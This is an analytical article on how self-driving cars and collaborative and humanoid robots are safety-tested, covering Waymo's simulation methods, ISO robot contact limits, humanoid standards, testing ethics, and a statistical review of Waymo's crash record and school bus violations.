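In the basic track test, engineers stage a near-collision. A dummy on a moving platform slides out from behind a parked van, and they record whether the car stops, how much room it leaves and, if it hits the dummy, its speed at impact.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses such tests before it starts driverless service in a new area. Its authors all worked for Waymo. In every test, the Waymo car has to respond to someone else doing something surprising, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd.

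Staff rehearse each conflict with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They mark the last point where the car can brake and a line the other participants should not cross. They replace people with dummies where the risk is too high. Because participants keep a safe distance, the recorded encounter is often milder than the conflict Waymo wants to study. Engineers can load the sensor recordings into a simulator and change the other road users' positions or speeds until the car has to brake or swerve hard. They generate the sensor data artificially when a scene is too dangerous to record or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram.

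Waymo thus uses the track mainly to supply material for simulation, where it does all the scoring. It used more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix. The possible collision was with a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of them and with a vehicle in the rest.

Waymo compares its software with a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The model represents a sober person who is looking at the danger when it begins, with response times fitted to recordings of real drivers. No real driver is that attentive all the time. The simulator also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model and keeps the best result, whereas a person would have to choose one. To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and also for all vehicles together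 and for all pedestrians and cyclists together.

The software met a standard that looks demanding, but Waymo chose the scenarios, set the model driver's response time and ran the test. Kusano and colleagues don't give collision counts, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the software passed. The scenarios also have no assigned probabilities, so the result can't be converted into a crash rate.

One episode in the paper shows a weakness of the comparison. The old software braked lightly for crossing pedestrians and passed close by them, while a new version braked earlier and harder. The new version had more simulated collisions. But the model driver starts from whatever approach the Waymo car has made, so the change affected the model too, and the software still met the standard. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, which may be right, but this comparison can't show whether a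 better driver would have avoided the dangerous situation. Koopman made that criticism of the Cruise robotaxi, which sped up while a woman was crossing its lane. Both of Waymo's measures also concern the impact itself, so they would probably miss what the Cruise car did after the collision.

### Checking the simulator against the track

Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a real track with the same software and soft dummies. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the car keeps driving itself even when it is about to hit a dummy. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

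These rules guard against false confidence, since a simulator that passes them should make the car look slightly worse than it is. But seventy scenarios are about half a percent of the total, and all of them involve soft targets, so nobody checks the simulated crashes between vehicles by crashing two real cars. The collision rule also compares only totals, so ten simulated collisions and eight real ones would satisfy it even if they happened in eighteen different scenarios. A case-by-case comparison would be much stronger evidence.

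Random variation seems to be a smaller problem. Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a scenario group rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in that group.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Past crashes provide test conflicts that engineers don't have to invent. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in the part of Arizona where Waymo operated. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. This study, too, was largely Waymo's own work.

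Many of the 72 crashes involved two vehicles, so the researchers could simulate those twice, with the software replacing first the driver who started the conflict and then the one who had to respond. Safe Car News' *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions* reports 91 simulations in total. The software replaced the driver who started the conflict in 52 of them and avoided the crash every time. In the responding role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%). According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the software made the remaining crashes less severe except where another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

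The perfect score is the less informative of the two because the test isn't hard. A driver who starts a fatal conflict has typically run a light, failed to give way or drifted out of lane, and police reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired. An automated car isn't impaired by alcohol or drugs, and it can avoid such crashes by following traffic rules, without any skilled manoeuvre. Avoiding them would still save lives.

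The responding role is harder. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's system with the NIEON driver in that role. Excluding crashes in which the Waymo car was struck from behind, the researchers found 16 conflicts that required an emergency manoeuvre.

| | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
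| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The injury figures look better for Waymo, which leaves 7% of the risk compared with the model driver's 16%, but they come from the same 16 cases and depend on a model of how impacts injure people. The model driver, which represents a sober, attentive person starting from Waymo's approach, would have prevented ten of these collisions, so much of Waymo's advantage over the original drivers comes from paying attention rather than from superhuman reflexes.

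Reconstruction can estimate how many human crashes the software would prevent, but not how many new ones it would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had. Uber's software, for example, repeatedly lost its record of which way Elaine Herzberg was walking, an error no human driver would have made. The reconstructions also used artificial sensor data, according to Kusano and colleagues, so their results depend on how well the simulator reproduces perception errors.

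### The same test run four ways

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, researchers have to run one test in both. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) presents itself as the first study to quantify this gap for self-driving systems. A later experiment went further and asked where the gap comes from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, which drove around obstacles on indoor tracks. They ran the same scenarios in four ways:

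- **Simulation:** the car, its sensors and the room are all simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moves across the real floor, but the software receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its real sensors, and a computer blends virtual obstacles into what they record.
- **Reality:** the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

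The two mixed methods test a real car against something simulated, so the car can't physically hit it. Feng and colleagues used the same idea in their track tests, where a real car drove among simulated traffic.

The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images straight into driving commands. The other located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

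| Test | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the four settings.

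An engineer who trusted the simulator would have tried to fix a fault on the hard course that the real car didn't have, and would have missed a fault that the same neural network showed when it drove the real car in the unfamiliar room.

Sensing explains most of the gap between simulation and reality. The simulated depth sensor was too accurate, so the simulation did not reproduce the errors that made the real car crash. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs of the hard course in simulation and all eight in reality, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

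The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, it turned left on a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m, an error of 45%. The error on right turns was 14%, perhaps because someone had calibrated the simulated car on them. Its stopping distance was 2 cm shorter than the real car's 18 cm. The acceleration results are harder to use because the simulated car apparently travelled 30% too far at an average speed 70% too low, which is impossible if the runs lasted equally long.

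These results come from a toy-sized car moving at around walking pace or slower past stationary obstacles, and several comparisons rest on a handful of runs. If the depth-sensor system's true failure rate on the hard course were the same in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 failures against 4 would still turn up about one time in 13. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about full-size cars. The conclusion about sensing is more believable, partly because Waymo reached a similar one. Kusano and colleagues write that results depend heavily on the fidelity of the sensor data, which is why they recorded it on a track.

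Stationary obstacles can't show how well a simulator reproduces people, but Waymo's work offers a partial measure. Its engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a real event in which a test driver took over from the software during a conflict that someone else had started. In 106 of them (25%), the situation was missing from the scenario library, which specialists had built from crash records and years of driving. Forty-six of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the library didn't cover. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the next city will have situations that the library still lacks.

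That figure measures missing situations. It is harder to test whether simulated people react realistically to a car, because a recording only shows how a pedestrian reacted to what one particular car did.

Few researchers measure whether a better simulator gives more accurate test results. A simulator can make a street look much more realistic and still wrongly predict whether the car stops. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 76% tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making scenes, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies (26%) reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

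### Keeping a robot at a distance

A robot in a shared workspace can protect people mainly by stopping before anyone reaches it or by moving so gently that contact does no harm. ISO, the international standards body, set out the calculations for both methods in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved them into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025.

For the first method, engineers calculate the smallest safe gap between robot and person:

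*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds to react to its sensor and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
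| *C* | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| *Z* | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.10 m |
| *S* | Smallest safe gap | 1.84 m |

This sum relies on a physical stopping test. Engineers run the real arm at full speed and full stretch with its heaviest load, trigger the stop, and measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels. Simulated values would be risky because brakes wear and loads shift.

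Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s, with equally strong brakes, shrinks the gap only to 1.26 m, because most of it comes from the person's movement and reach. A sensor that detects an outstretched arm sooner would save more space. The specification usually assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a gap of 2.40 m.

The formula also assumes that the sensor can detect the person wherever they are, but the sensor on the driverless forklift in Washington State could not do this.

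### How hard a robot may touch

In the second method, the robot may touch people but has to stay below limits on force and pressure. These are some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 for a person whom the robot is pressing against something:

| Body region | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
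| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg. The limits are twice as high for a brief knock after which the person can move away. The head and face get no higher limit, and designers should prevent contact with them wherever practicable.

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it pushes on someone's breastbone with 130 N through a corner of 1 cm², the force is acceptable but the pressure is too high. Rounding or padding the corner would bring the pressure within the limit without slowing the robot.

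The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The specification uses the 75th percentile of those thresholds. Taken literally, this means about three-quarters of the volunteers would feel some pain at the limit. A robot that meets the limits can therefore still hurt someone, but this doesn't make the limits dangerous, because pain usually starts well before injury. The force limits come from a review of earlier research and aim to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise. The specification warns that the pressure values rest on a single study in a little-researched field.

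Engineers test a robot by making it hit a measuring device instead of a person. The device has a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, a soft pad that imitates skin and flesh, a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film. The spring that represents the abdomen compresses by 1 mm for every 10 N of force, while the one for the hand takes 75 N per millimetre. Engineers treat the peak force in the first half second as the impact, and any force that remains after that as clamping.

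They can estimate the result beforehand with a simple formula:

*F* = *v* √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(person) + 1/*m*(robot)

Here *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. If a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg hits a chest, which the specification treats as 40 kg with a stiffness of 25 N/mm, it reaches the 280 N limit for a brief knock at 0.54 m/s. A free hand counts as only 0.6 kg and gets pushed aside, so the robot can move at 1.35 m/s before it reaches 280 N. A hand resting on a table can't move away, so the robot reaches 280 N at 0.26 m/s, and it must also back off quickly enough for the force to fall below 140 N.

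The same robot at the same speed can pass or fail depending on whether there is a table behind the hand, so certifying the robot arm alone is not enough.

The formula also implies that a simulator underestimates the force by 29% if it makes the body part half as stiff as it should be. Huck and colleagues scored simulated impacts against permitted forces in their search for dangerous worker behaviour, so an error of that size could move a case across their threshold. Measuring the worst few cases on a real device would be a sensible last step.

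### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Both methods for shared workspaces depend on the robot being able to stop and stay in place, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

If the robot falls roughly like a stiff, uniform pole 1.7 m tall toppling from its feet, then by the time it has tilted 30 degrees, its head has moved forward 0.85 m and is travelling at 2.6 m/s. That is nearly five times the speed at which the arm in the last example reached the chest limit. If the stopping distance in the separation formula has to cover the robot's full height, the gap in the earlier example grows from 1.84 m to 3.39 m, not counting how far a person walks while the robot is falling. Few workplaces could keep people that far from a robot they are meant to work beside.

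A humanoid could crouch or sit down before its motors switch off. But then the emergency stop has to leave the power on for another second or two, while the robot is controlled by the software that may have caused the problem. Testers would need to trigger stops throughout the robot's stride, including when it is carrying loads, on slopes and near a dummy. They would also need to cut the power outright, since batteries and cables can fail too.

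No finished international standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to the proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial arms leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. By June 2026 it was a committee draft out for consultation, with further votes to come before publication. It covers balancing robots with legs or wheels in workplaces where the public has little or no access. It excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part is to cover how companies install and use these robots.

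In the United States, NIOSH is still asking which tests or measures would show how safe humanoid robots are under realistic working conditions. This is one of eight questions in a request for information it published on 23 November 2026, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). Others concern the most serious hazards, the best safety controls, and how the risks and benefits compare with those of other robots. NIOSH notes that humanoids may run software that changes after delivery, which experience with fixed robots doesn't fully address. It is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, and the notice proposes no rules.

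China has moved faster on standards, although the first ones mostly measure ability. Six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Under these standards, a robot should walk steadily at 1 m/s or more on flat ground and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm. They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. That limit softens collisions while the robot is walking, but it doesn't soften the impact if the robot falls on someone, because the speed of a fall comes from gravity. One of the six standards covers simulation platforms, so that different companies' robots take the same virtual tests. This will make results comparable, but every robot could still score too well if the shared simulator is easier than the real world.

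Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced consultations on planned mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports that a new international standard tests walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that rarely trips is safer to stand next to, but testing how well it climbs stairs doesn't measure the harm to a person below if it falls.

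*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls. The standards lagged behind the technology.

### What testers may not do to people

Researchers may ethically expose volunteers to mild, brief discomfort if the volunteers understand what will happen and can stop at any time, but may not risk breaking their ribs to measure the force required. The Mainz researchers therefore stopped where pain began. Evidence about worse injuries comes from accidents, cadavers, animals and crash-test dummies. Cadavers have no muscle tension and can't report pain, and engineers designed most crash-test dummies for car crashes, not for a slow squeeze against a table.

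The volunteers were also healthy adults. Children, frail older people and pregnant women are the hardest groups to recruit for such studies, and they are the people a household or care robot would meet. Waymo's injury estimates have a similar gap, because its injury curves for pedestrians don't account for age. To compensate, Waymo counts a simulated collision with a child as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian. This is a reasonable safety margin, but it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

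Surprise is difficult to study for the same reason, since testers may not drive a real car at an unsuspecting pedestrian. A dummy never glances at the car, hesitates or changes its mind, so a track test gives the prediction software few cues to use. Kusano and colleagues add that the guided soft targets used in place of vehicles can't match every speed or sideways movement. Trained staff can move naturally but know what is coming, and people in virtual reality know that nothing can hit them.

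Recordings of everyday driving avoid much of this artificiality, since the people in them were really surprised and in danger. The response times in Waymo's model driver come from such data. But researchers can study only the conflicts that happen to occur, which are few, and can't repeat one with a single detail changed.

Public roads are the most realistic test available, but the ethical problem is also most serious there because other road users have not consented to the risk. Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car, had not agreed to be part of the test, unlike the volunteers in Mainz, who could also say stop.

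## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to compare its driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (95% fewer) and 841 fewer with any reported injury (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which someone else ran into a Waymo.

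### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo bases the human side of the comparison on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far.

The benchmark for human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts every Waymo that crashes, so the human rate has to count every human-driven car that crashes. Crashes in American police reports involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark based on the number of crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

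NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries.

The largest adjustment is for location, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city:

expected crashes = Σ (Waymo's miles in area *i*) × (human crash rate in area *i*)

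Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80 million miles downtown and 20 million in the suburbs, the benchmark is 340 crashes. With an even split, it would be 250.

Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. A crash counts as serious only if the police report also records an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

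Raw crash totals are a poor substitute for these rates. The Denver newspaper Westword reported more than 1,600 collisions since 2020, but that total grows with mileage, and federal rules long required companies to report even trivial contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### Three serious crashes against 58

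Waymo's headline percentages hide how few serious crashes there were. Its published rates and reductions imply these counts:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of humans | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

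The expected numbers add up to 59 because of rounding.

With three events, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 85% to 99% below the benchmark. Data from single cities are less informative. For example, a fleet no better than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering Atlanta's mileage without a serious crash.

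San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles, so the result depends on its high benchmark. Classification also matters because the count is only three, and one more case would change the reduction from 95% to 93%. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, too late for these data, in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another. One person had life-threatening injuries. If the police class the injury as serious, this crash could add two to Waymo's total because the method counts vehicles.

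The count of injury crashes is much more reliable. Waymo had about 183, compared with an expected 1,024. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is between 79% and 85%.

### Is the mileage enough to compare deaths?

At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a local estimate. In four of Waymo's urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. This estimate is higher partly because it counts a two-car crash that kills one person as two involvements.

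By August 2026, three people had died in crashes that involved driverless Waymos:

- In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, an unofficial list, puts the Tesla's speed at about 95 mph and reports that police arrested its driver. NBC Bay Area called this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
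- In Tempe on 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into the back of it and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed the rider. That driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the same sequence.
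- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV threw a pedestrian about 9 m into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had detected him from about 46 m away and slowed from 24 to 5 mph, and he hit its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

None of these accounts blames the Waymo. Much of the detail about what the cars did comes from the company.

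Only the San Francisco and Tempe deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. Two fatal crashes against an expected six would be a 67% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 96% fewer to 20% more. The expected number may also be too high, because the local figure includes fast suburban roads that Waymo may use less often.

Waymo's record doesn't establish whether its fatality rate is below the national rate. If only deaths that a Waymo caused are counted, there are none on record, and the formula for death-free miles requires about 272 million miles to show with 95% confidence that a fleet is below the 2025 national rate. Waymo was less than a million miles short of that in June and, at more than four million miles a week, has certainly passed it since. But the formula counts every death, and excluding two of them after seeing the circumstances makes the test easier to pass. With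 both included, the required mileage roughly doubles. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not fill this gap. The category includes deaths, and the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are probably two of Waymo's three cases. If so, Waymo had one nonfatal serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 52. The overall reduction comes almost entirely from nonfatal crashes.

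### An independent recount

Teoh and colleagues avoided Waymo's correction for unreported crashes by judging which automated-vehicle crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read the crash descriptions that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the crash happened off public roads, a human was driving, or the incident wasn't a crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged that 22% were or might be worth reporting to the police.

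Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower. Counting the "maybe" cases against Waymo made the comparison stricter.

The results varied by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was only 35% lower, and with 25 crashes the true reduction could be as small as 4%. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes, too few to conclude much.

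The two studies' human benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely: Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive most. The location weighting is therefore the first thing to examine in any challenge to Waymo's result.

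Only a very large error would overturn the result. If Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall from 58 to 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be 91% fewer. For injuries, a deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own count, which includes minor and alleged injuries, with the uncorrected IIHS benchmark. Waymo's rate is then 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. These figures are rough because the periods differ, but the cars seem to be safer whichever benchmark is used, although the size of the difference varies.

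### Criticisms and replies

Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that anyone can download its crash lists, mileage and benchmarks and repeat the calculation. Its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The IIHS study is the best answer to the call for independent evaluation, although it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote, many of them partly redacted. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

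Insurance claims provide another check. They reflect fault, since a liability claim usually alleges that the insured driver caused the harm. In a peer-reviewed 2024 study, Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims over 3.8 million miles. A later study by the same partners covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo took part in both studies, but it has less influence over the number of claims because they come from people with a financial reason to file them.

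The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a robotaxi could beat this average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues likewise say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurance study offers a partial substitute by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features. The reductions barely change, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Careful drivers would match Waymo's rate of injury crashes only if their own rate were 82% below the average.

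Waymo's cars drive in cities that get little snow and that the company has mapped in advance. Local benchmarks account for much of this because they compare the cars with people driving on the same streets. But they can't show how the cars would do elsewhere, including on freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. This may work against Waymo, because 41% of its reportable crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

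Many robotaxis have nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. If every Waymo had been occupied and people had been hurt at the higher rate, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would have been 66% instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore explain some of the advantage but not most of it. Waymo adds that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

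Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive without passengers. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this understates how much driving it could add. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a robotaxi would have to drive 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

The crash record measures the cars and their remote assistants together, so the objection that cars with occasional human help aren't truly autonomous hardly matters for crash rates. It matters more for growth, since a fleet ten times the size may need many more assistants working just as well. Assistants can also make mistakes, as one of the school bus cases shows.

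### Where the average hides a weakness

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

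Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but so far Waymos don't seem to get hit from behind more often than other cars. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle cases, another driver hit the back of a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Other drivers ran into Waymos at a rate 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, although the margin of error includes no difference. Some rear-end crashes may still happen because Waymos brake when human drivers don't expect it.

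A crash record also can't show whether a careful driver would have avoided an unlucky collision. On 23 January 2026, a 9-year-old got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica and ran into the road from between stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, though a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 m before the crash site. The collision appears in Waymo's data as one pedestrian injury, which doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a line of parents dropping off children. The NTSB is still investigating.

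### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. Some stopped or slowed before passing.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter that software updates had dealt with the problem. The district recorded five more violations after that letter, bringing the total to 19, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's reply, which NHTSA published.

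Waymo finished installing another update on 17 November and filed a recall in December. It said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January. The NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to an existing investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

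An incident in Austin on 12 January shows why a software update might not be enough. A Waymo facing a school bus was the first vehicle to stop, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation could have revealed this failure only if its disturbances included wrong answers from remote assistants.

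On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to examine whether the update was adequate, since most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo installed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is probably larger than the public lists suggest, because at most ten of Austin's first 24 violations came after the update, which is less than the majority NHTSA reported. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, the later changes may have worked, though some violations may have gone unnoticed or uncited.

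Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around buses is hard to check. Human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations that school year, according to School Bus Fleet, but they also do nearly all the driving. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Even if it had driven them all within that school year, they would be only about 0.2% of the 9.4 billion miles that people drive on the urban area's surface streets in a year. Waymo's 24 violations would be the same share of about 11,000. So if the district recorded fewer than 11,000 violations, Waymos probably passed stopped buses more often per mile than human drivers did, at least before the later fixes. This estimate is crude because the school district covers only part of the urban area. A proper comparison would use the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus, which isn't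 public.

Waymo's safety chief said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the bus incidents involved a collision. The incidents therefore do not raise the crash rate. Even if one had killed a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the headline reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

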